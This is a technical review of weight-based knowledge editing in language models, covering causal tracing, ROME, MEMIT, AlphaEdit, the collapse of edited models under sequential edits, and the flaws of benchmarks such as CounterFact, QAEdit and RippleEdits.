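Tracing and editing differ in ways that might hide a real connection. Tracing measures how the model recovers a true answer from a noisy prompt, while the usual edit makes the model give a false answer to a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks and tried each with ROME, with MEMIT spread over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows the most that tracing improved predictions of the rewrite score beyond what the choice of layer already predicted. The example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

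| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 | Constrained fine-tuning |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the answer to the noisy prompt likely on the clean prompt | 1.5 | ROME |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 | Constrained fine-tuning, one layer |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 | Constrained fine-tuning, five layers |
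| Fact Forcing | Make "Spain" likely despite noise on the subject | 3.2 | Constrained fine-tuning, five layers |

Only Fact Forcing shows even a modest link, and only with fine-tuning. With ROME, tracing added 0.3 points. Hase and colleagues attribute the link to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, made little difference in the other tasks. Fact Forcing has little practical value, since nobody needs to edit a model so that it answers correctly when its embeddings are noisy. Tracing hardly helped with erasure or amplification, which is more surprising because knowing where a fact is would seem most useful for deleting or strengthening it.

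### Storage that could be anywhere

Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the role of the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens, though they add that a fact-by-fact test would also make the second claim stronger. In their view, tracing measures where the model's states carry information about a fact, while editing measures where an intervention can change the answer. Since information builds up over the layers, an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others have contributed.

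The ROME paper contains a partial reply. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP modules could store any given fact equally well. If so, an edit should succeed in any of these layers, whichever one held the original fact. The trace of a single fact should then not predict the best layer among them, which is consistent with the near-zero correlations.

But the conjecture also weakens the argument it was meant to complete. If a middle layer can accept a fact that it didn't hold before, a successful edit there shows that the layer can store the fact, but not that the fact was stored there before the edit. The conjecture also covers only the middle layers, whereas ROME's rewrite scores stayed high at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J. Both teams cite 2021 work by Zhao and others on reordering a transformer's layers, Meng and colleagues as showing that the order matters little, and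 Hase and colleagues as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposes a way that an edit can work in a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. The paper starts from a problem with distributed interchange interventions, which copy only the part of an activation that lies along a direction $v$ from one prompt to another. The copy can change the answer only if the two prompts differ along $v$ and movement along $v$ affects the output. But $v$ can combine two unrelated directions that each supply one of these properties. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, because the matrix $W$ that follows maps it to zero. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value on both prompts.

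A module with two internal activations is enough to show this. Let $W = (0, 1)$, so the output is just the second activation, and let the activations be $k_A = (1, 0)$ on one prompt and $k_B = (-1, 0)$ on the other. The output is 0 on both prompts, so the module does not distinguish them. The activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, so patching from the first prompt into the second along $v$ adds $(1, 1)$ to $k_B$. The result is $(0, 1)$, and the output becomes 1, a value neither prompt produces. Copying the whole activation would have left the output at 0.

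In a real MLP module, such as those in GPT-2 XL, $W$ turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 outputs, so it must ignore at least 4,800 independent directions. Makelov and colleagues used the Stanford group's search procedure to find directions along which patching in activations from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often changed the answer. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that $W$ ignores, and copying the whole activation did almost nothing. In the task with John and Mary, they found an even more effective direction after replacing the module's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is little evidence of what the module learned.

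For an activation $k$, ROME's update adds $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$ to the module's output. Removing the component of $k$ along a direction $v$, which can now have any length, adds $-(v^{\top}k)\,Wv$. Both are a fixed vector multiplied by a number that depends on $k$. To imitate an edit, $Wv$ must point the same way as $\Lambda$, and $v^{\top}k$ must vary with $k$ roughly as $-(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$ does. This is possible because adding any of the ignored directions to $v$ changes how $v^{\top}k$ varies with $k$ without changing $Wv$.

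Makelov and colleagues computed such directions for ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, the imitation closely matched the edit in rewrite score, direction and total change to the module's output. Without the ignored part of $v$, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The imitation therefore depends on information about the subject that the activations contain but the original matrix discards. They also showed that, conversely, each successful patch along a direction corresponds to a rank-one edit with nearly the same effect on the model.

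On this account, ROME only needs a layer where the activations identify the subject and from which a new output can still affect the prediction, whether or not the old fact is stored there. Many layers meet both conditions, which would explain why edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little. Makelov and colleagues point out that an edit can legitimately use a dormant pathway, since it is supposed to change the model. Its success doesn't show that the fact was there before. The range where the match is close begins just above layer 18, though, so the evidence is weaker for ROME's default layer. Makelov and colleagues also judged the edits by rewrite score, so their results don't explain why generalization peaks where it does.

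### The Stanford reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these directions illusions. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, so even a good explanation may include some of them.

Their counterexample is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$. The units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit contributes to the output. The obvious direction to patch is therefore (0, 0, 1). Patching along it from a run on 5 into a run on 1 correctly changes the output to 5. But this direction has a component that the output weights cancel out, and removing that component leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output reaches only 1.8. The correct direction therefore looks like an illusion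 under the test that Makelov and colleagues used.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the factual experiment for fitting each direction to one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Such a direction may have no effect on other facts. It also supports only a trivial account of the model, in which the output is the second prompt's answer.

The counterexample shows that removing the ignored part isn't a reliable test by itself. Copying the whole activation separates the cases better, because it also gives 5 in the Stanford network but had almost no effect on GPT-2 XL's choice between Paris and Rome. Even then, the module could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.

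The complaint about a single pair of facts is a good reason not to treat these directions as general features of the model. It matters less for the argument about ROME, because ROME also fits its value vector to one fact. Wu and colleagues do not discuss rank-one edits in the main text of their reply. Even if "illusion" is the wrong word, the algebra shows that an edit can succeed when the edited matrix did not previously store the fact.

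### Random locations that work as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, later studied a different behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's Llama that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector to their outputs. When Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random heads, it worked much less well, which seemed to confirm that the chosen heads were special.

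They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained directly to favour truthful answers over false ones. The chosen heads now did about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but random sets of heads often did too. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five worked as well as the larger edits, though none of the five stood out in the probes. The chosen heads' original advantage apparently came from a weak editing method that suited them better.

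ROME's value vector also comes from a search for whatever produces the desired answer, and a powerful search can succeed in many places. But the two cases differ in three ways. Truthfulness is a general tendency, which may be easier to shift from anywhere than the location of one landmark. The trained truthfulness edits were also not entirely local, because their strength could depend on the outputs of other heads in the same layer. And ROME's sweep already included the kind of comparison that overturned the truthfulness result, and the same optimized edit generalized worse in other places. So the sweep gives some evidence that the middle layers at the last subject token are a good place to edit, even though it can't show that the original facts were stored there.

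### Better localization for unlearning

If causal tracing doesn't help to edit a fact, another way of locating knowledge might. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), from three universities and Google DeepMind, tested this in *Mechanistic Unlearning* for both editing and unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model). They distinguish methods that measure only a component's effect on the output, including causal tracing, from methods that look for "fact lookup", the stage at which the model adds a fact to its representation of the subject.

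They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and located the lookup layers differently for each dataset:

- For a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the hidden states, and chose the MLP modules in the layers where accuracy rose sharply.
- For CounterFact, where answers don't fall into a few categories, they first found the components that directly raise the score of the correct answer. They then chose the MLP modules that contribute most through those components.

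They made the edits by fine-tuning only the selected components, not by using ROME. They trained the model to give the new answers while preserving other facts and ordinary text prediction. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, and the whole model, among others. Most of the selections had the same number of parameters.

The clearest result came from edits that gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any correct answers recovered for the second half suggest that the edit had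 hidden the old knowledge without removing it. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

The choice of components made little difference, however, when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, or every player in another sport, to golf. On CounterFact, the lookup edits did better on multiple-choice questions, but retraining recovered almost nothing for any method, so the retraining test couldn't distinguish between them.

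Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about output-based methods, which often did no better than updating the whole model, but they dispute that localization is useless for editing. The two sets of results conflict less than this disagreement suggests. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for each model and dataset, and did not test whether each athlete's own trace predicts where to edit facts about that athlete. Hase and colleagues had also found that the choice of layer can matter, while the trace of a single fact adds little.

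The comparison may also be unfair to ROME's use of tracing. Selecting components by causal tracing mostly changed those that turn stored knowledge into an answer, whereas Meng and colleagues had used their traces to pick middle MLP modules at the subject, which is closer to what Guo and colleagues mean by fact lookup. The unlearning results also add a more demanding standard for an edit, which is that it should resist retraining and a new question format. Meeting that standard is better evidence that an edit reached the source of an answer than a high rewrite score is, because an edit that merely overrides the old fact should leave it recoverable.

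Researchers still draw different lessons from this work. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) treats ROME and MEMIT as strong evidence that localized changes can edit some kinds of knowledge. This is a weaker claim than saying the knowledge was stored where the edit was made, and Hase's results don't contradict it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hase's paper as a caution about editing, but reports that removing certain attention heads can remove specific capabilities. Removing a component tests whether the model needs it, which a successful edit does not test.

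None of these experiments has an independent record of where a fact is stored in the model, so researchers have to judge a proposed location by the results of intervening there. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this problem with a testbed for measuring how precisely methods locate what a model is supposed to unlearn.

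## Writing thousands of facts

ROME's formula handles one key and one value, but a company that kept a model up to date by editing would have thousands of facts to change, and new ones every week. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which writes a list of facts into several layers in one operation. All four researchers who wrote the ROME paper also worked on MEMIT, and the team was at the same three universities.

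### Choosing the layers

MEMIT starts with causal tracing. Meng and colleagues traced 501 facts that GPT-J got right, using the same noise as before, and repeated the freezing test. Freezing the MLP modules removed much of the effect of restoring states in the lower layers, but less after layer 8. Freezing the attention modules instead hardly changed the effect.

The researchers had used such results to pick one layer for ROME. For MEMIT they chose the whole range of layers in which the MLP modules mattered. In GPT-J these were layers 3 to 8, counting from 0 (layers 4 to 9 in Hase and colleagues' numbering, which starts from 1). In the larger GPT-NeoX they chose layers 6 to 10. Every MLP module adds its output to the same running vector, so several small additions can have the same effect as one large one, and earlier research had suggested that smaller weight changes do less harm.

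### From a target state to six weight changes

MEMIT then proceeds in two stages.

1. For each fact, find a target state $z$ for the last subject token at the top of the range, layer 8. Gradient descent finds it much as in ROME, but the published objective has no penalty for essence drift. Instead, Meng and colleagues limit the change to three quarters of the length of the original hidden state.
2. Change the MLP modules from the bottom up, so that together they move the hidden state $h$ at layer 8 to $z$. Layer $l$ has to supply the share

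$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h}{8 - l + 1}$$

The target for layer 3 is therefore a sixth of the gap. MEMIT then runs the model again, because editing layer 3 changes the input to all later layers, and sets the target for layer 4 at a fifth of the remaining gap. The target for layer 8 is all of the rest. If every edit met its target exactly, each would close a sixth of the original gap. In practice the edits fall short, and those in later layers make up some of the difference.

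Within each layer, the task is again a least-squares problem. Let $K_0$ hold the keys already in use and $M_0$ their outputs, let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts and $M_1$ the outputs wanted for them, and let $C = K_0K_0^{\top}$, as in ROME. MEMIT looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - M_0\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - M_1\|^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(W+\Delta)(C + K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top} + M_1K_1^{\top}$. ROME's assumption that the old matrix already fits the old pairs, $WC = M_0K_0^{\top}$, removes the unknown $M_0$. With $R = M_1 - WK_1$ for the errors that the old matrix makes on the new facts, the result is

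$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\big(C + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

### A compromise instead of a constraint

Where ROME fits the new pair exactly, MEMIT puts old and new pairs into one sum and accepts some error on both. The difference is easiest to see with a single new key $k$ and error $r$, where the formula becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{1+q}, \qquad q = k^{\top}C^{-1}k$$

This is ROME's update with $1+q$ in place of $q$ in the denominator. It moves the output in the same direction, but only $q/(1+q)$ as far. In the earlier two-by-two example, $q$ was 1.25, so MEMIT's formula would move the output 56% of the way, from (1, 1) to about (1, 2.1) instead of (1, 3).

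The scale of $C$ now matters, although it cancels out in ROME. Multiplying $C$ by ten in the example cuts the movement to 11%. Meng and colleagues set the scale with a factor $\lambda$, and used 15,000 for GPT-J. Raising $\lambda$ protected other subjects and kept the text fluent but weakened the new facts. The overall score was best at about 10,000.

An exact version couldn't in general satisfy 10,000 requirements at once, because the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 columns. Exactness does help, however, when there are only a few facts to edit. Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits then carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, though with slightly lower specificity.

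### Ten thousand edits

The main experiment inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J. MEMIT wrote them all at once, while ROME wrote them one after another. The zsRE scores are the percentage of prompts for which the model's top prediction is correct. The CounterFact scores again compare only two objects.

| Editor | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighbourhood |
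|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, repeated | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2 on CounterFact. Choosing between two words at random gives 50%, so the edited model had apparently lost the ability to tell the objects apart. Its score on unrelated zsRE questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%, which confirms this. Fine-tuning did respectably on CounterFact, but the fluency score fell from 622 to 294, and Meng and colleagues describe its text generation as a complete failure. MEMIT's fluency was 620. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, MEMIT reached 97.2% efficacy, 82.2% on paraphrases and 70.8% on neighbours.

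MEMIT took 7.4 hours to edit the 10,000 facts, and ROME took 12.3. MEMIT's run included 6.5 hours of finding the target states one by one, which could be done in parallel. ROME's edits can't run in parallel because each one starts from the matrix produced by the previous edit.

The team also tried two more realistic uses. They wrote the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, and the edits scored 100% on the original prompts and 94% on paraphrases. After they wrote in the constellations of 289 stars, the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 86%.

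Because zsRE prompts are questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned to answer a question, not that it will use the fact in ordinary text. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts in question form and then asked the model to complete a sentence such as "The architect of Villa Kampen is". The model failed to give the new answer about 70% of the time.

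### What repetition does to a matrix

The table also compares two ways of editing, since MEMIT inserted all the facts at once. Real updates arrive over time, which calls for sequential editing, where each edit is applied to an already edited model. Sequential editing can go wrong in three ways.

The first is interference between keys, since every ROME edit also changes the outputs for keys that overlap with the edited one. Suppose an unrelated subject receives 1% of each edit's change. After 1,000 edits, the shifts add up to about a third of a full edit if their directions are unrelated (0.01 × √1000 ≈ 0.32), or ten full edits if they all point the same way.

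Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones. ROME enforces only the newest key-value pair, and it uses a $C$ computed before any editing, so it does not specifically protect the keys of earlier edits.

The third problem is that the weights grow. Each edit adds another matrix to them, and unless these additions cancel, the edited layer's output grows too. Later modules rescale the running vector before they use it, so an oversized output from one layer shrinks every other layer's contribution.

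Gupta and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, observed this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact facts, never editing a subject twice, and applied them in sequence. With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the neighbourhood score declined steadily. The model also gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model failed abruptly. It lost almost all the earlier edits, could no longer do the tasks, and new edits stopped working.

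A single edit triggered this failure. After one of these "disabling edits", the edited layer was about 400 times as far from its original weights, on the researchers' measure, as after a normal edit. Gupta and colleagues report the same two phases, gradual and then catastrophic forgetting, for MEMIT. The usual scores were little help in predicting the failure, because efficacy stayed near 100% until the end.

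### Collapse after one edit

When a disabling edit comes late in a sequence, the earlier edits might explain its effect, but ROME can also disable a previously unedited model with its first edit. *AlphaEdit* (2024), which introduces the next method, cites two studies of such collapses, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* and *The Fall of ROME*.

*The Fall of ROME* traces the fault to ROME's division by $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*$. This product is positive when both keys are the same, but the code used the average key over random snippets in one place and the key of the bare prompt in the other. The two keys can differ greatly when the subject is the first word of the prompt, and the product can then come close to zero. In the two-by-two example, replacing the second (1, 1) with (1, −0.2) would cut the divisor from 1.25 to 0.05 and greatly enlarge the change. The paper proposes using the average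 key throughout, which removes one cause of collapse but leaves the other three problems.

### AlphaEdit and the unused directions

AlphaEdit, by Fang and colleagues, restricts the weight change to prevent interference. It takes a sample $K_0$ of keys for knowledge that should survive and finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ whose eigenvalues are numerically zero. These are the directions in which the sampled keys have no component. The matrix $P = U_0U_0^{\top}$, where the columns of $U_0$ are these eigenvectors, keeps the part of a key that lies in those directions and removes the rest. A weight change of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ then doesn't alter the layer's output for the sampled keys, since $\tilde\Delta P K_0 = 0$.

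Within that restriction, AlphaEdit minimizes

$$\|(W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\tilde\Delta P K_p\|^2 + \lambda\|\tilde\Delta P\|^2$$

The first term fits the new facts, whose values are $V_1$. The second addresses the overwriting problem by including $K_p$, the keys of all previous edits. The third limits the size of the change.

Suppose keys have three entries and the preserved keys use only the first two. To edit the key (1, 1, 1), AlphaEdit changes only how the matrix responds to the third entry, so the preserved outputs stay the same however large the change is. But if the new key were (1, 1, 0.1), the change would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the output for any other key with a 1 in third place would shift ten times as much as the output for the edited key. AlphaEdit also protects only the sampled keys, and as edits accumulate, they fill up the directions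 those keys leave unused.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested AlphaEdit independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They wrongly describe MEMIT as having no term that protects old knowledge, since $C$ does that. MEMIT balances preserving old knowledge against storing new facts, whereas AlphaEdit restricts its edits so that they cannot change the old knowledge.

In their tests, AlphaEdit reached 99.3% efficacy and 93.4% on paraphrases in Llama-3-8B after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Both scores are within a point of the published figures, and the method did similarly well in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. However, the neighbourhood score in Llama-3-8B fell from 89.5 to 69.0, a drop similar to the one in the original paper. AlphaEdit's guarantee for the sampled keys evidently doesn't cover the similar subjects that an edit is most likely to disturb.

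Suresh and Hariharan then went well beyond the 3,000 edits of the original evaluation. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models scored no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the unused directions may have filled up. That would not explain why GPT-J was almost perfect again at 10,000, and they leave open whether this recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. It is also suspicious that four models of different sizes and designs failed so completely at the same point. Llama-3-8B shows other signs of damage. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000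 edits, and its performance on a test of when to refuse unsafe requests dropped sharply after about 5,000. There seems to be good evidence that a limit exists, but not for where it is.

AlphaEdit also worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% efficacy and a neighbourhood score that fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. It failed on Google's Gemma-2-2B, where all three scores moved to around 50%. That model rescales each MLP output before adding it to the running vector, which may alter the change AlphaEdit calculated. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored near 50% both before and after editing, so its result is more informative about the test than about AlphaEdit.

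The quality of the text that edited models generate is another open problem. Suresh and Hariharan got incoherent output and traced part of the problem to a bug in the released text-generation code. Fixing the bug helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, so editing itself may cause harm that tests that compare two probabilities don't detect.

### A harder test in 2026

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested editing under conditions closer to practice, applying the edits one at a time and letting the model answer in its own words. Many earlier tests had fed the model the opening words of the correct answer and scored each next word. In this study, a second language model judged whether the whole answer meant the same as the target, and it agreed with human judges in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

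The table gives reliability, the percentage of edited zsRE facts that the model then states correctly. In the "one edit" columns, each fact was the only edit to a fresh model. In the "all edits" columns, one model received the full dataset of more than 1,000 facts before the test. A dash means the researchers give no result.

| Editor | Llama-2-13B, one edit | Llama-2-13B, all edits | Qwen3-14B, one edit | Qwen3-14B, all edits |
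|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 0.5 | 68.5 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 32.6 | 0.0 | – | – |
| RECT | 59.4 | 1.2 | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 37.7 | 28.1 | – | – |
| WISE | 31.4 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| GRACE | 47.8 | 47.4 | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| SCR | 70.4 | 68.8 | 49.3 | 85.4 |

ROME scored below the unedited model on both. RECT, a later editor in the same family, did no better. Even with a single edit, ROME's efficacy falls from near-perfect on the older tests to between 57% and 69% when the model has to produce the answer itself.

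The editors that still worked after the full sequence of edits mostly avoid changing the original weights. WISE puts new knowledge into additional parameters. GRACE keeps it in an external memory, but on Llama-2-13B it answered only 3.8% of paraphrased questions after the full sequence, so it mostly works only on the exact prompt. SCR stores the facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt, which makes answers slower. It answered 61.0% of paraphrased questions on Llama-2-13B and 74.6% on Qwen3-14B.

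Among the methods that rewrite existing weights, AlphaEdit was clearly the most durable. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ren and colleagues tracked the decline step by step:

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80% | 73% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 79% | 74% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 69% |

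MEMIT had handled 10,000 facts in one batch, but here it failed somewhere between 500 and 1,000 facts when they were added one at a time, so success with one large batch does not predict success with sequential edits. AlphaEdit reached 69%, but it also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 14.3% to 8.4%, and the model rarely drew correct inferences from the new facts. The researchers could not get AlphaEdit to work on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B, although they report scores for the larger Llama-2-13B.

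Ren and colleagues tested a DeepSeek reasoning model on five sets of mathematics problems, where it averaged 53.5% before editing. It scored zero after 100 ROME edits but 53.1% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. These results are less uniform than their conclusion that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities, whatever the algorithm. The decline that Suresh and Hariharan measured in Llama-3-8B suggests that AlphaEdit postpones such damage without preventing it.

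The theory behind the conclusion is also weaker than the measurements. It starts from the fact that hidden states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the states by $c_k$ along direction $k$, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

where $n$ is the number of sampled states and $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ their typical size along that direction. In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest $\sigma_k$ is about 75 million times the smallest, so even a slight shift can be huge in relative terms along the weakest directions. Ren and colleagues argue that these distortions spread through later layers and build up with each edit.

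A large relative change need not matter, though, if the model doesn't use the direction, and the researchers don't claim that it does. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, $R_k$ exceeded 1 in over 99.9% of directions in most of the layers they measured. The three editors scored almost the same, yet one of them ruins a model within 50 edits and another still works after 1,000. Over longer sequences, reliability fell as $R_k$ rose for ROME and MEMIT, but the correlation was weak for AlphaEdit. Both quantities change as edits accumulate, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis. Three teams have measured ROME's collapse under sequential editing on different models with different tests, so the evidence for that collapse doesn't depend on the theory.

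### Who did the scaling

The university researchers behind MEMIT scaled up ROME's update, and their GPT-J experiments needed only one workstation graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The evidence on limits also comes from outside the companies. Gupta's group was at Berkeley, Suresh and Hariharan list themselves as independent, and Ren's team came from East China Normal University, Westlake University and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

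Companies appear in these studies mainly as suppliers of open models. Meng and colleagues suggested that a firm might want to give a model specific knowledge of its own products, but none of these papers reports a company doing so. A firm that tested weight editing on a stream of updates and saw the failure rates of 2026 would have had good technical reasons to choose another method.

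## Checking what an edit has changed

A high benchmark score is not enough reason to rely on an edited model. One would also want to know whether the model states the new fact in ordinary use, whether related answers change too, whether the edit works when the prompt doesn't name the subject, and whether anyone could find or remove the edit. A failed check can result from a flaw in the editing method or in the test.

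### Does the model state the new fact?

On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object is more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris leaves "Paris" at 2% and "Seattle" at 1%. The edit would count as a success, but the model may never mention either city because 97% of the probability lies elsewhere. This problem hardly affects ROME's results on the edited prompt itself, where the new object's average lead in probability in GPT-2 XL was close to the maximum. The lead was much smaller on paraphrases, so the new object could still be improbable in some of the successes there.

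Yang, Sun and colleagues, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the search company Baidu, tested edits with natural questions in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola), taken from three existing collections. For each question a model had got wrong, they edited the correct answer into a fresh copy of the model, then let that copy answer freely. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% accuracy on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

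That average includes two editors that did very badly, GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%). ROME, in a version with the faulty key corrected, did better:

| Model | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, free answer | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 95.5 | 58.5 | 99.6 | 83.6 |
| Mistral-7b | 84.5 | 55.5 | 96.5 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8b | 98.7 | 69.1 | 99.9 | 87.7 |

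Scores also fall on CounterFact, so QAEdit's harder questions explain only part of the drop. The "usual test" here is stricter than comparing two probabilities, but it still feeds the model the correct answer along with the question. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) calls this teacher forcing. Even if the model would have started its answer with "Pablo", the test supplies "Horacio" and gives credit if the model then predicts "Coppola".

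Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions to measure the effect of each difference between the two tests. Their results for ROME form a sequence, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | ROME's score |
|---|---|
| None (usual test) | 98.5 |
| A task instruction comes before the question | 93.0 |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 |
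| A second language model judges the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 |

The last change matters most. The usual test cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model writes after that point. One edited model kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". The sizes of these steps are approximate, since ROME reached 69.1% on the same model with the full set of questions, and sampling error can't explain a gap that large.

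The test is flawed because it supplies the correct answer and uses it to trim the output, and a user has no correct answer to do either with. The rambling is at least partly due to ROME, which optimizes its value vector to produce the new object without accounting for the text that follows. But Llama-3-8b appears to be the version without chat training, which may ramble after any answer.

Other work supports the general finding. Ren's team measured single-edit scores for ROME in a similar range. Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues found in *Long-form evaluation of model editing* that their scores for longer texts had very little relationship to the older scores for short completions.

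### Do the consequences follow?

If a fact changes, other facts should change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues at Tel Aviv University and Google call these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits with six kinds of test. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

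| Test | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
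| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is unchanged |

The two compositionality tests are multi-hop questions, which require the model to chain facts together. For example, to name the profession of Prince's new sibling, the model has to link Prince to Carminowe, and then Carminowe to his profession.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editors on five models. The editors could change the requested fact but did poorly on most of the six tests of ripple effects on related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt scored best, and larger models handled ripple effects better. The benchmark scores these effects only for edits that first pass a basic check, so comparing editors on it takes some care. In experiments by Park and Jo, between 18 and 99 edits out of 100 passed, depending on the model and method. Because of this flaw in the test, an editor that succeeds on only 18 easy facts could outscore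 one that succeeds on 99.

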